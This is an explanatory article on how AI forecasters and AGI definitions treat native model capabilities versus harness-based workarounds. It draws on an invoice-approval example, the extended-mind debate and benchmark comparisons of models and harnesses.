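# Native capabilities and scaffolded workarounds in judging AI milestones

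## What is the difference between a native capability and a workaround?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers determined by training. A native capability is something the model can do using only its weights and ordinary input, without aids built for the task. A workaround gets much the same result with an outside aid, such as a search engine or a file of notes, or with a different strength of the model that makes up for the missing capability. The distinction comes up often in AI forecasts. Forecasters treat the arrival of a capability that models still lack, such as learning on the job, as a milestone, while developers are often working to produce the same effect without it.

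### Weights and the context window

A model's weights are numbers that control how strongly one unit in the network influences another. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. After release they normally stay fixed. Praising or correcting a model in a chat doesn't change them, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer. When a product seems to remember a user from last week, its software has stored some text in a separate database and added it to the model's input.

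One reason companies leave a model's weights alone is that new training tends to overwrite what earlier training put there, sometimes suddenly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It is a large part of why continual learning, which means acquiring and keeping new knowledge and skills from experience after deployment, remains hard. Developers can fine-tune a finished model by training it a little further on a chosen set of examples. An inexpensive form of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that takes up about as much memory as a short phone video. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for amending recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

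Information can also be in the context window, which is all the text the model can refer to while it generates a response. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the model's training data. Developers measure its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so the model's window holds about 2,500 pages.

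Given a few examples of an unfamiliar notation in its context window, a model will often continue it correctly, although its weights have not changed. This in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated in 2020, lasts only as long as the examples stay in the window. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the result to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories and follows the present conversation but cannot form new memories. The model has a vast store of knowledge in its weights and a large working memory, but it has no way to move information from working memory into the weights.

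### The kinds of workaround

A model with fixed weights can be adapted only through its input. This is the key premise of *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that keeps its experience in an external store of skills. So many workarounds resemble one another for the same reason, since most are ways of choosing which text is in the context window at a given moment.

On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls. The harness, which some people call a scaffold, is the program around the model that feeds it input, keeps its history, runs its tools and carries out its actions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, but it says the makers of products such as Claude Code call the whole thing a harness.

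The simplest thing a harness can do is put everything relevant into the context window and leave it there. This use of long context gives the model a memory that lasts for one job. But every extra page requires more computation, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* warns that response quality degrades as a conversation grows. Compaction addresses both problems by replacing the older part of the history with a shorter summary. The model can then keep working past the limit of the window, though it loses whatever the summary left out.

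Retrieval keeps documents outside the context window, searches them when a question comes up and inserts the best matches into it. It can provide facts from a store far larger than any window, as when a chatbot searches the web. Tools add abilities as well as facts. The model outputs a structured request, such as a calculation or a database query, and the harness executes it and returns the result as text.

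Notes files carry text from one session to the next. Anthropic's coding program Claude Code starts each session with a fresh context window, and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of file that carry information over: instructions that people write, and notes that Claude writes for itself from their corrections. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a similar feature for developers of other applications, a directory of files that the model can create, read, update and delete.

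Pipelines are a different sort of aid. People decide the steps and their order in advance, and one or more models carry them out. The pipeline supplies the plan, and often a good deal of knowledge about the job.

### An assistant that must learn how a firm approves invoices

Suppose a firm wants an assistant to approve its invoices. The written policy requires a purchase order for every invoice, but the accounts clerks also follow two unwritten rules. They pay the haulage company without a purchase order if the bill is under £400, because the warehouse books lorries by telephone, and in the last week of a quarter they send anything from the Leeds office to the finance director first.

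Engineers could gather several thousand past invoices, each with the clerks' decision, and fine-tune the model on them. If that works, the assistant handles a haulage invoice correctly with no guidance about haulage in its context window. Fine-tuning requires training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and carries some risk of forgetting. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, consider these burdens prohibitive for many organisations. Changing a rule later may also be awkward. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of adapting one small model, Qwen3-8B. Methods that trained the model towards its own earlier outputs accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards for correct answers, handled outdated facts better. If the haulage limit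 rose to £600, whether the assistant learned the new limit might depend on the training method.

Putting a long history in context requires no training. The harness loads six months of invoices, decisions and emails into the window, and the model picks up the pattern from the cases. This can work well. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, streams of related tasks in four settings, including one code repository and one database, and replayed its own earlier attempts in the window. They scored each task before the model had any experience of it, so any gain had to come from the other tasks. Average success rose from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates by reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. With past cases in view, the model looked things up less, but it also frequently skipped inspecting the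 current case. An assistant that has seen many similar invoices may likewise stop reading new ones. The weight updates partly restored the checking.

Retrieval can't find a rule that is unwritten. A search for the policy on haulage returns the purchase-order rule, which gives the wrong answer. Retrieval works better if the store also holds past invoices with the clerks' decisions, because the search can then return a few similar cases for the model to learn from in context. But someone has to add those cases, since plain retrieval adds nothing to its own store.

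With a notes file, the assistant has to make a mistake before it can learn from it. It rejects a haulage invoice, a clerk corrects it, and the model writes a note for next time: when the haulage company bills under £400, pay without a purchase order. Tablan and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this, using 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank and a memory system that their own company builds. The comparison agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. Using the model Mistral Large, it failed 84 of the tasks on all four tries. When the same model could also write and consult notes, its success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline if it learned only whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times if it saw the correct actions after a failure. In the second condition, it solved 22 of the 84 at least once. These numbers call for some caution because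 the tasks repeated, so a note from the first attempt could help with the second attempt at the same task, which is easier than applying a lesson to a new customer. Even with that help, most of the 84 stayed unsolved.

Finally, the firm could hire a consultant to spend two days with the clerks, work out the rules and build a pipeline. A model reads the supplier, amount and office off each invoice, ordinary code checks them against a table of rules, and a model drafts the email. This may well be the most reliable version, but the model has learned nothing about the firm, so someone has to tell the consultant when the clerks' habits change.

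| Route | What remains after the session | Who supplied the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Weight update | Changed weights, or an adapter | The clerks, through past decisions that engineers selected |
| Long history in context | Nothing in the model; the harness must load the history again | The clerks, through past decisions; the model infers the pattern afresh each time |
| Retrieval | The document store, as it was before | Whoever wrote or filed the documents |
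| Notes file | Text that people can read and correct | The clerks, through corrections; the model words the rule |
| Pipeline | The program and its table of rules | The clerks, by interview; the consultant words the rule |

The clerks are the original source in nearly every case, so the more telling difference is who turned their habits into something reusable. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Continual Learning in Transition* about the rule files that programmers keep for coding assistants. These files improve over time, but because people improve them, Hou and colleagues don't call this continual learning. They reserve that term for systems that acquire and update capability through their own interaction with the world. By that standard, there is a case for calling the self-written notes continual learning, but not the pipeline.

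Where the text is stored also matters, because notes kept outside a model can be used by other models and other people. Tablan and colleagues found that Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it read notes accumulated by Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet's rose by about 7 points when it read Mistral Large's. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* describes a workplace assistant whose notes belong to a chat channel, with notes from public channels shared across the whole workspace. A clerk who corrected the assistant in a public channel would in effect be teaching it for everyone. Weight updates are harder to share, because an adapter trained for one model can't simply be used with a different one.

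### From the bare model to the task-specific harness

Real systems range from native capabilities to workarounds, and it is hard to draw a line between the two, though one could call the weight update native and the other four routes workarounds.

The bare model, with its weights, one input and one output, is at the native end of the spectrum. This includes in-context learning, since the model learned during training how to use examples in its context window. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers is slightly closer to using a workaround. The reasoning text sits outside the weights and helps the way scratch paper helps a person with long division. Few people would call it a workaround, presumably because the model produces all of the text and nobody has added any knowledge of the task.

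The developer's own general-purpose harness, such as Claude Code, comes next. Its makers built it without knowledge of the task at hand, and people use it unchanged across many tasks. Anthropic notes that anyone who evaluates an "agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together, and Hugging Face notes that two products on the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses differ. The task-specific harness, such as the consultant's pipeline, is at the far end, because people have put knowledge or strategy for one task or family of tasks into it.

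Compaction can fall between a native capability and a workaround. It began as something outside software did to a model. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced a coding model as the company's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows by compaction, and reported that it had worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours. The model's weights had been trained for the procedure, but the program running it still had to detect that the window was filling and start a new one. The summary need not be prose. OpenAI describes the item that its current compaction service passes from one window to the next as opaque and not meant for people to interpret, so it seems closer to part of the model's internal state than to written notes. Working for 24 hours is therefore only partly native to such a system. It is more native than if an outside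 program wrote the summary for a model not trained to use it, but less native than if the model needed no summary.

The invoice adapter is awkward in the opposite way. It is in the weights, so by location it counts as native, but engineers chose its training examples for a single job, and it is no use for travel claims. A general-purpose harness that lets the model keep notes is entirely outside the weights, yet it would work for travel claims without changes. Components outside the weights usually take more human work for the particular task, but these two are exceptions. For forecasting, the amount of task-specific work seems more informative than location.

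### What a single success means for timelines

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, among others, regards the lack of continual learning as a major bottleneck to general AI. Suppose a company announces that its assistant has learned a firm's unwritten rules and makes the same decision the clerks would on 98% of invoices. A forecaster who shares Patel's view has to decide how much to revise their forecast.

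If the assistant learned through some general mechanism, it should be able to move on to travel claims and then supplier contracts without an engineer's help. The bottleneck is gone or going, and timelines based on it should shorten. If the consultant's pipeline did the work, each further job requires another consultant. The firm gets its invoices approved, but the assistant still lacks the capability, and progress across the economy would depend on how fast people can build such pipelines. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors use the term "capability contortion" for cases where a model's strength in one area covers a profound weakness in another. A forecaster who mistakes a contortion for a native capability will expect too much of the model on the next task.

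A notes file in a general-purpose harness is harder to judge. It might carry over to the next department without extra work, or it might fail as the notes pile up. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* that if the model stays fixed while its external memory grows, the memory either grows without bound or has to be compressed, which risks discarding something critical. The 98% figure is compatible with both outcomes. A forecaster would learn more from moving the same system to the travel desk, without rebuilding anything, and counting how many corrections it needs there.

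## Does a capability count if it depends on outside aids?

Suppose the invoice assistant keeps good notes and rarely repeats a mistake. Some people would say it has learned the job, and others that it is only relying on its notes. They may agree on every fact about the assistant and still disagree about what it means to have a capability. Researchers who define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the breadth of human ability, have to take a position on this before they can write a test, and their positions differ. Philosophers were already having a similar argument about people and their notebooks in the 1990s.

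### Capability contortions

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to have at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten broad abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists based on more than a century of work on test results. The abilities include reasoning, mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory storage, and each contributes up to 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 0% for long-term memory storage.

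The zero follows from how the memory tests are run. In one, the AI reads a 3,000-word story and has to recount the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another, a user asks it to always use the Oxford comma and checks a week later whether it still does. Before asking, the tester has to open a new session, which clears the original text from the context window, and switch off external tools. A model with fixed weights then has nowhere to store the story or the instruction. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but any newer model with fixed weights would presumably get the same zero under these conditions.

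Hendrycks and colleagues argue against counting workarounds on the premise that a general intelligence has each of the separate abilities of a well-educated adult. To test for one ability, a tester must prevent the system from using a different one to reach the right answer. A long context window uses working memory to imitate long-term memory, and retrieval uses search to imitate it, so success with either doesn't show that the system has long-term memory. They call this kind of substitution a capability contortion and warn that people who mistake it for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

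They also claim that long context takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Retrieval, they argue, compensates for a model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training, and hides its lack of a memory that grows with private experience. They describe the overall effect of these contortions as a brittle illusion of generality.

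These claims can be tested by measuring what a long-context job costs, lengthening the job until the work gets worse, or giving the system an unfamiliar task to see whether it fails. The results may change as developers improve their methods. The coding model that OpenAI reported working for more than 24 hours with compaction fell short of "days or weeks", but it went well beyond what fits in one context window.

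No such result could change the score, however. If a notes system cost almost nothing, never got worse as it filled up and worked equally well in every office, a model that relied on it would still get 0% for storage with external tools switched off. Hendrycks and colleagues are choosing a definition here, and evidence about cost or brittleness can't settle whether they chose well. They are open about some of their other choices. They call their equal weights one of many possible configurations, and they warn that the total can mislead, since a system with a kind of amnesia could get 0% for storage and still score 90% overall.

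It is hard to tell from the definition which aids to switch off during testing. GPT-5 answered the questions in "Auto" mode, which decides whether to write out its reasoning before answering. Written reasoning uses a strength in producing text to make up for a weakness in working things out in one step. That seems much like a contortion, yet the testers left it on. Expense can't distinguish written reasoning from a contortion, because long reasoning is expensive too, and training a model costs far more than either. Nor can the distinction be that a contortion relies on somebody else's help, if the model wrote its own notes. The instructions for the memory tests give internet search as their example of an external tool, but it isn't obvious whether a product's own notes folder is one too.

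Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module, such as a LoRA adapter, that continually adjusts the model's weights to take in experience. So a module that stores experience as numbers could pass, while one that stores it as sentences would fail, even if the two systems behaved identically. Human memory depends on modules too. People with severe damage to the hippocampus, a small brain structure, can't form new memories of events, but nobody would test a healthy person's memory with the hippocampus switched off.

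A better defence of the definition is that separate tests help with diagnosis. If a product performs well only because of its notes folder, a buyer would want to know that before the folder fills up or somebody deletes it. This is a good reason to run the test without notes, but not obviously a reason to let that result decide whether the product can remember.

### Capabilities rather than processes

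Google DeepMind researchers had earlier proposed the opposite rule. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them, the first of which is to focus on capabilities, not processes. They argue that whether a machine thinks is a separate question from what it can do, and that the latter is easier to measure and more important for judging its effects. Morris told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*) that how models produce their outputs raises important scientific questions, but that her group wanted to be practical.

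By this rule, a notes file is only a mechanism. If a clerk corrects the assistant once and it handles the next haulage invoice properly, it has learned about haulage, wherever the harness stores the correction. But a workaround also has to be general to count towards AGI. Morris and colleagues grade systems by generality as well as performance, and they treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. They put calculator software in the category "No AI", even though it does arithmetic better than any person. The consultant's invoice pipeline would get no credit towards AGI, however accurate it was, because it does only one job. A general-purpose harness with a notes file might get some, if it could also learn to handle travel claims and supplier contracts.

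They don't offer a test for applying this to hard cases. They leave open which tasks a general system must master, how many, and whether a benchmark should allow tools. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, gives their framework only partial credit for testability because the framework sets out requirements for future benchmarks but includes no set of tests that anyone could run now.

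Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a later Google DeepMind group that included Morris, came closer to a procedure and confronted the problem of tools directly in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They also divide intelligence into ten faculties, though not quite the same ten, and deliberately take no view on how a system implements its memory. They recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools and modules, because developers often don't disclose how a product works inside, its parts may be hard to separate, and a score for the bare model wouldn't describe what people use.

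Burnell and colleagues see drawbacks in crediting the score to the whole system. A better harness then makes the model look more intelligent, which they compare to concluding that a calculator makes its owner more intelligent. Some tests also lose their meaning. A system that can search the internet will do well on questions about historical events, but its score will reflect searching rather than memory. The researchers think testers will have to consider each test separately, and that at the very least the human comparison group should have the same tools as the AI.

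The two approaches differ less in practice than in their slogans. Burnell and colleagues start from capabilities, but they see the case for restricting tools when the aim is to measure one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues start from the underlying abilities, but they judge them by behaviour and would accept a memory module of the right kind. They disagree about which parts belong to the system. *Real AGI*, an essay whose author spent more than two decades studying how the brain performs complex thought, suggests a position in between. Human thought already depends on several subsystems working together, so a language model with added memory can count as a single entity. On this view, the searchable text memories of current agents are a poor form of episodic memory, which is memory for particular events.

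### Otto's notebook and a model's notes

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, asked where a person's mind stops and the rest of the world begins. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Turning it 90 degrees this way takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about a second. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. Their general claim, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that if we would count a process as thinking were it to happen in the head, we should also count it as thinking when it happens outside.

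They then extend the claim from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook, and goes to 53rd Street. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also believed it before he looked it up.

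They don't extend this to every reference book. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and automatically trusts what he reads there. They add, with less confidence, that he had consciously accepted each fact earlier and wrote it down for that reason.

How well a model's notes file meets these conditions depends largely on the harness. Claude Code carries its notes into each new session, so it consults them about as constantly as Otto consults his notebook. A large folder that the model has to decide to open meets them less reliably, because the model might skip it, much as the model that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested often skipped inspecting the current case.

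Notes become harder to access as their number grows. A page of notes already in the context window is as available to a model as anything can be. With thousands of notes, the harness or the model has to search, and a search for "purchase order" may miss a note about lorries. Clark and Chalmers accept some difficulty of access. They credit an imagined woman with beliefs even though her memory has a slow connection to the rest of her brain, but they would hesitate if she had to struggle and got mixed results.

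Meeting the trust condition isn't always desirable. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a false address if somebody tampered with his notebook, but leave the question open. If a workplace assistant takes its notes from a shared channel and accepts them without question, one careless colleague can give it a false rule about haulage, which it will then apply for everyone. An assistant that checked its notes against the policy would be safer, but by this condition its notes would be a little less like memory.

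On past acceptance, it is unclear whether a model ever consciously accepts anything. A weaker test is whether the system itself adopted the fact and recorded it. Notes that a model writes after being corrected meet this test, but instructions written by people do not, nor do notes from another model, such as those from Claude Sonnet 5 that raised Mistral Large's success rate. Hou and colleagues give a similar reason for refusing to call improvements in human-written rule files continual learning.

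So if one accepts the argument about Otto, there is a fairly good case that a short notes file that the model writes for itself and the harness always loads is part of the system's memory. Adams and Aizawa reject that argument in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They open with a joke that the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of a fallacy, inferring that an object is part of a thinker's mind because it interacts closely with the thinker. Nerve cells drive the muscles they connect to, but they aren't parts of those muscles. On their view, however often Otto uses his notebook and however much he trusts it, this shows only that the two are closely connected.

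Adams and Aizawa think that whether something counts as thought depends on the nature of the process. They propose that thought must involve content that doesn't get its meaning from convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because people agreed on what the marks stand for, whereas states of Inga's brain have meaning without any such agreement. Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive. *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010), a reply to them, objects that they also have no theory of how mental states get their content.

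Their criterion is hard to apply to AI, because one can also doubt whether the states inside a language model have meaning of their own. If they don't, neither the notes file nor the weights meet the criterion, so it can't distinguish between them. Their observation that brains and gadgets process information by different principles is easier to apply. They say this is part of why a person can recognise faces in varying conditions and a DVD player can't. Notes and weights also store information differently. A person can read, correct or delete a note exactly, which is hard to do with something a model learned in training, and a note has no effect in a session where nobody loads it. A system that relies on notes and one that relies on its weights may therefore perform equally well today but fail in different circumstances, which matters to a forecaster even if the question about minds doesn't.

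Clark and Chalmers' conclusion is also narrower than the milestone forecasters care about. They argue that Otto has a belief about a street, not that he has regained the ability to form memories, and his doctor would be right to keep treating him for Alzheimer's disease. Likewise, a notes file full of true statements about invoices doesn't show how well the system learns skills that are hard to write down.

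### A calculator and an open-book exam

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker manages to say while tired or distracted. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines had neglected this distinction. A machine may fail a test because a superficial limit keeps it from showing what it can do, and a fair comparison would put people and machines under similar limits.

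Workarounds usually raise the opposite worry, that observers will credit a system that performs well with a competence it lacks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine with a good score on an exam for humans can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could. An exam tests a few of a candidate's abilities, and we assume the rest because human abilities tend to come together. That assumption is weaker for a machine that reached its score differently from a person.

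Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, stress the related distinction between mechanisms sufficient for a task and those necessary for it. Earlier work had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks need feedback mechanisms, but they found that this might not be true. Similarly, if a model with a notes file does a month of bookkeeping, the bookkeeping doesn't require memory in the weights. This doesn't show that the model has such a memory, or that the next job can be done without one.

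Arithmetic is the simplest case. The test that Hendrycks and colleagues use includes plain calculations, such as 2,405 times 61, and word problems, such as how many pens Janet has after buying several bags of them. They disable tools for both. Someone who has never learned to multiply can use a calculator to get 146,705 for the first problem, and we would say they can find the product but can't do long multiplication. In the word problem, a person with a calculator still has to work out which numbers to multiply and which to add, so most of the competence being tested remains their own.

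Philosophers would still disagree about whether the calculator is part of the person's thinking. As Gertler summarises Clark and Chalmers' position, a calculator that someone keeps clipped to her and uses consistently may be part of her cognitive processing. Adams and Aizawa would say it remains a device she is holding. An employer who wants correct totals can ignore the dispute until the calculator breaks or she mistypes a digit. Native skill then becomes useful, partly as a check on the aid. If she knows that 2,400 times 60 is 144,000, an answer of 14,670 will look wrong. For models, the dispute over basic arithmetic has lost most of its importance, since GPT-5 got full marks on a test that disables tools.

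An open-book exam is closer to retrieval. If a law student may bring her contracts textbook, the exam tests whether she can find the right rule and apply it to an unfamiliar dispute, rather than whether she can recite it. She still needs some knowledge of her own, because she has to suspect that a rule about mistaken identity exists before she can look it up. The assistant had this problem with haulage invoices, when it found the written policy and had no reason to look for an exception. If the student passes on new questions, we can reasonably credit her with competence at law with a book to hand, which is how most lawyers work. If her copy contains a friend's model answers to the exam questions, she has shown very little, because the friend has done the work, much as the consultant did in the invoice pipeline.

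Most people accept both open-book and closed-book exams as legitimate, and examiners choose the rules based on what they want the certificate to mean. ARC Prize has to make the same kind of decision about which harnesses to allow on its reasoning tests for AI.

### Minds, economic forecasts and safety thresholds

Much of the disagreement goes away once people say why they want the answer. Clark and Chalmers themselves allow that in intermediate cases, such as a notebook its owner consults only sometimes, the answer may depend on the context of the question.

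Anyone asking whether an AI has a mind like ours has good reason to care how it works inside. For that purpose, it is fair to test its memory without its notes, and the argument over Otto is relevant. A system that rereads a diary every morning may be a different sort of thing from one that remembers yesterday, even if the people who work with them can't tell them apart.

An economic forecast needs information about the price and reliability of the whole system, including the labour of building the harness. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their score doesn't directly predict automation, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. Suppose the assistant reloads six months of history for every invoice, at 30p a time, and a clerk's time costs £3 per invoice. The firm should buy the assistant, even though the reloading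 is inefficient in the sense that Hendrycks and colleagues complain of. If a dispute with a supplier then runs for eight weeks and the history no longer fits, the firm needs a clerk again. A forecaster of economic effects should therefore keep their claims about cost, scale and brittleness but drop their rule against external tools.

Safety thresholds should treat workarounds more generously. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that policy should depend on specific dangerous capabilities, namely sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, and not on whether a system qualifies as AGI. It points out that an AI could be a national security concern but fail to qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes.

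A cyberattack does the same harm whether the skill behind it was in the model's weights or in the harness. Evaluators therefore have reason to test a model with the strongest harness a capable attacker could build, even one full of human expertise, although relying on that expertise would count against the model in an argument about AGI. Testing with a weak harness would make the model look safer than it is. The danger can also grow after release, with no change to the weights, if somebody writes a better harness.

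Fully autonomous research is different because the threshold itself requires that no people be involved. If engineers have to redesign the pipeline for each new research problem, their labour still limits how fast the work can go. To judge the danger, an evaluator has to ask how much human work went into the harness and how much more the next problem would need.

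## How can credit be divided between a model, its harness and the people who built it?

The invoice assistant's 98% match with the clerks' decisions depends on the model, the program around it and the work of the people who wrote that program. Evaluators can learn a good deal about the model and the program by swapping each for an alternative. The builders' share is harder to measure because their knowledge remains in the program even when they are no longer working on it.

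### Swapping parts and removing them

One experiment holds the model fixed and changes the harness. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that an AI carries out by typing commands. On its public leaderboard in June 2026, the model GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a harness that also runs other companies' models (Vaughan, 2026). Vaughan credits the harness with the whole 5.2-point difference.

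The same leaderboard also allows the reverse comparison, with the harness fixed and the model changed. Within Claude Code, Opus 4.7 scored 69.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%, a difference of 9.2 points. The size of each gap depends on how different the two models or harnesses were, so these results don't show that models matter nearly twice as much as harnesses. Including a very bad harness would have made harnesses look much more important.

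A finer method is to remove parts of a system one at a time, which researchers call ablation. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent in which one component writes a proof, a second looks for errors and a third revises. With tools switched off, Aletheia scored 93% on a set of Olympiad-level problems. Gemini Deep Think, DeepMind's reasoning system without this loop, scored lower on the same base model at every amount of computation tested, so the loop deserves some credit. The effect of removing web search would depend on how the model had been trained. Internet access alone wasn't enough to stop it inventing references, but fabricated papers became much rarer after extensive training in tool use.

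Ablation can also mislead when a system has redundant parts. If the haulage rule is in both the assistant's notes file and its document store, removing only one of them doesn't change the result, and a careless evaluator might conclude that neither was useful.

None of these swaps would reveal that the builders had put the answers into the harness. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe a harness for TAU-bench, a test of airline customer service, that gave the model worked examples that included actual questions from the test. Any model would have benefited, so comparing models inside that harness would have looked normal. They discovered the leak only when they analysed the logs, after paying for the runs, and threw the results out.

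The best protection is to test on tasks the builders never saw. In February 2026 mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, which gave entrants a week to solve ten research questions with their models. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematicians chose questions unlikely to be in the training data. A fresh question tests the builders as well as the model, because the builders can't have written a strategy for it in advance.

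### When each part makes the other more useful

Suppose an evaluator tries two models in two harnesses and gets these success rates on the same tasks:

| | Minimal harness | Rich harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 30% |
| Strong model | 40% | 90% |

Replacing both the model and the harness raises success from 10% to 90%, a gain of 80 percentage points. If the evaluator upgrades the model first, the model adds 30 points and the harness then adds 50. If the evaluator upgrades the harness first, the harness adds 20 points and the model then adds 60. Both accounts are correct, but the harness contributes more in the first and the model contributes more in the second.

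Credit is hard to divide because the model and the harness interact. The better model alone adds 30 points and the better harness alone adds 20, but the remaining 30 appear only when the two are combined. This could happen if the better harness lets a model run tests on its code, and only the better model can work out from a failed test what went wrong. It therefore makes no sense to ask which of the two produced those 30 points.

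One can still split them by a rule. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a coalition, averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could arrive. Here there are two orders:

- Model: (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 points
- Harness: (50 + 20) / 2 = 35 points

With two contributors, this means splitting the shared 30 points equally. Under this rule, the credits always add up to the total gain, interchangeable contributors get equal credit, and a contributor that never makes a difference gets none. An evaluator could add the builders' written advice about the task as a third contributor, but would then need results for eight combinations instead of four and would average over six orders.

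The 45 and the 35 have limited meaning because they depend on the starting point and the unit of measurement. If both models had scored 0% in the minimal harness, with the same results as before in the rich one, the harness would get 60 points and the model 30, even though the finished system would be the same and still score 90%. In points, the rich harness helps the strong model more (50 against 20), but as a ratio it helps the weak model more (3 times against 2.25 times).

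Shapley values are also little help with decisions. A firm that already has the strong model should expect the rich harness to add 50 points, rather than its Shapley value of 35. A forecaster needs to know whether the gain would carry over to other tasks, but the Shapley value is the same whether the harness is general-purpose or task-specific. It also doesn't reflect whether the harness took an afternoon to write or a team spent a year on it.

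### Experiments with real models and harnesses

Interactions like this occur in practice. Kapoor and colleagues ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. On Online Mind2Web, where the AI has to navigate websites, they tried two harnesses. Claude models did better in BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so the best harness depended on the model.

They also compared task-specific harnesses with a general-purpose one. The task-specific harness was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks an AI to reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24. This is fairly strong evidence that human knowledge of the task was still improving accuracy in 2025. One of their best-known comparisons is weaker evidence for the importance of harnesses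 than it seems, because the model changed along with the harness. It shows a ninefold difference in cost, $171 against $1,577, for results within two percentage points of each other, but the cheaper run used GPT-5 in SeeAct and the more expensive one used Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse.

METR (2026) found much smaller effects. METR is a nonprofit that measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half of the time. It compared its general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, with commercial ones. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again, while Triframe has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before carrying one out. METR tested Claude Code against ReAct using Opus 4.5, and Codex against Triframe using GPT-5. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code came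 out ahead in 50.7% of samples and Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. Preliminary measurements suggested that the better harness still depended on the model, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the practical improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models, and that METR's chart misses this improvement because METR uses its own harness. A reply in the comments on METR's behalf says that METR had tested both products. Both sides may be right. As METR notes, people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes, whereas its tests leave the model to work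 alone. A harness that makes it easy for a programmer to step in would improve what the programmer and model achieve together without raising the score of a model working by itself.

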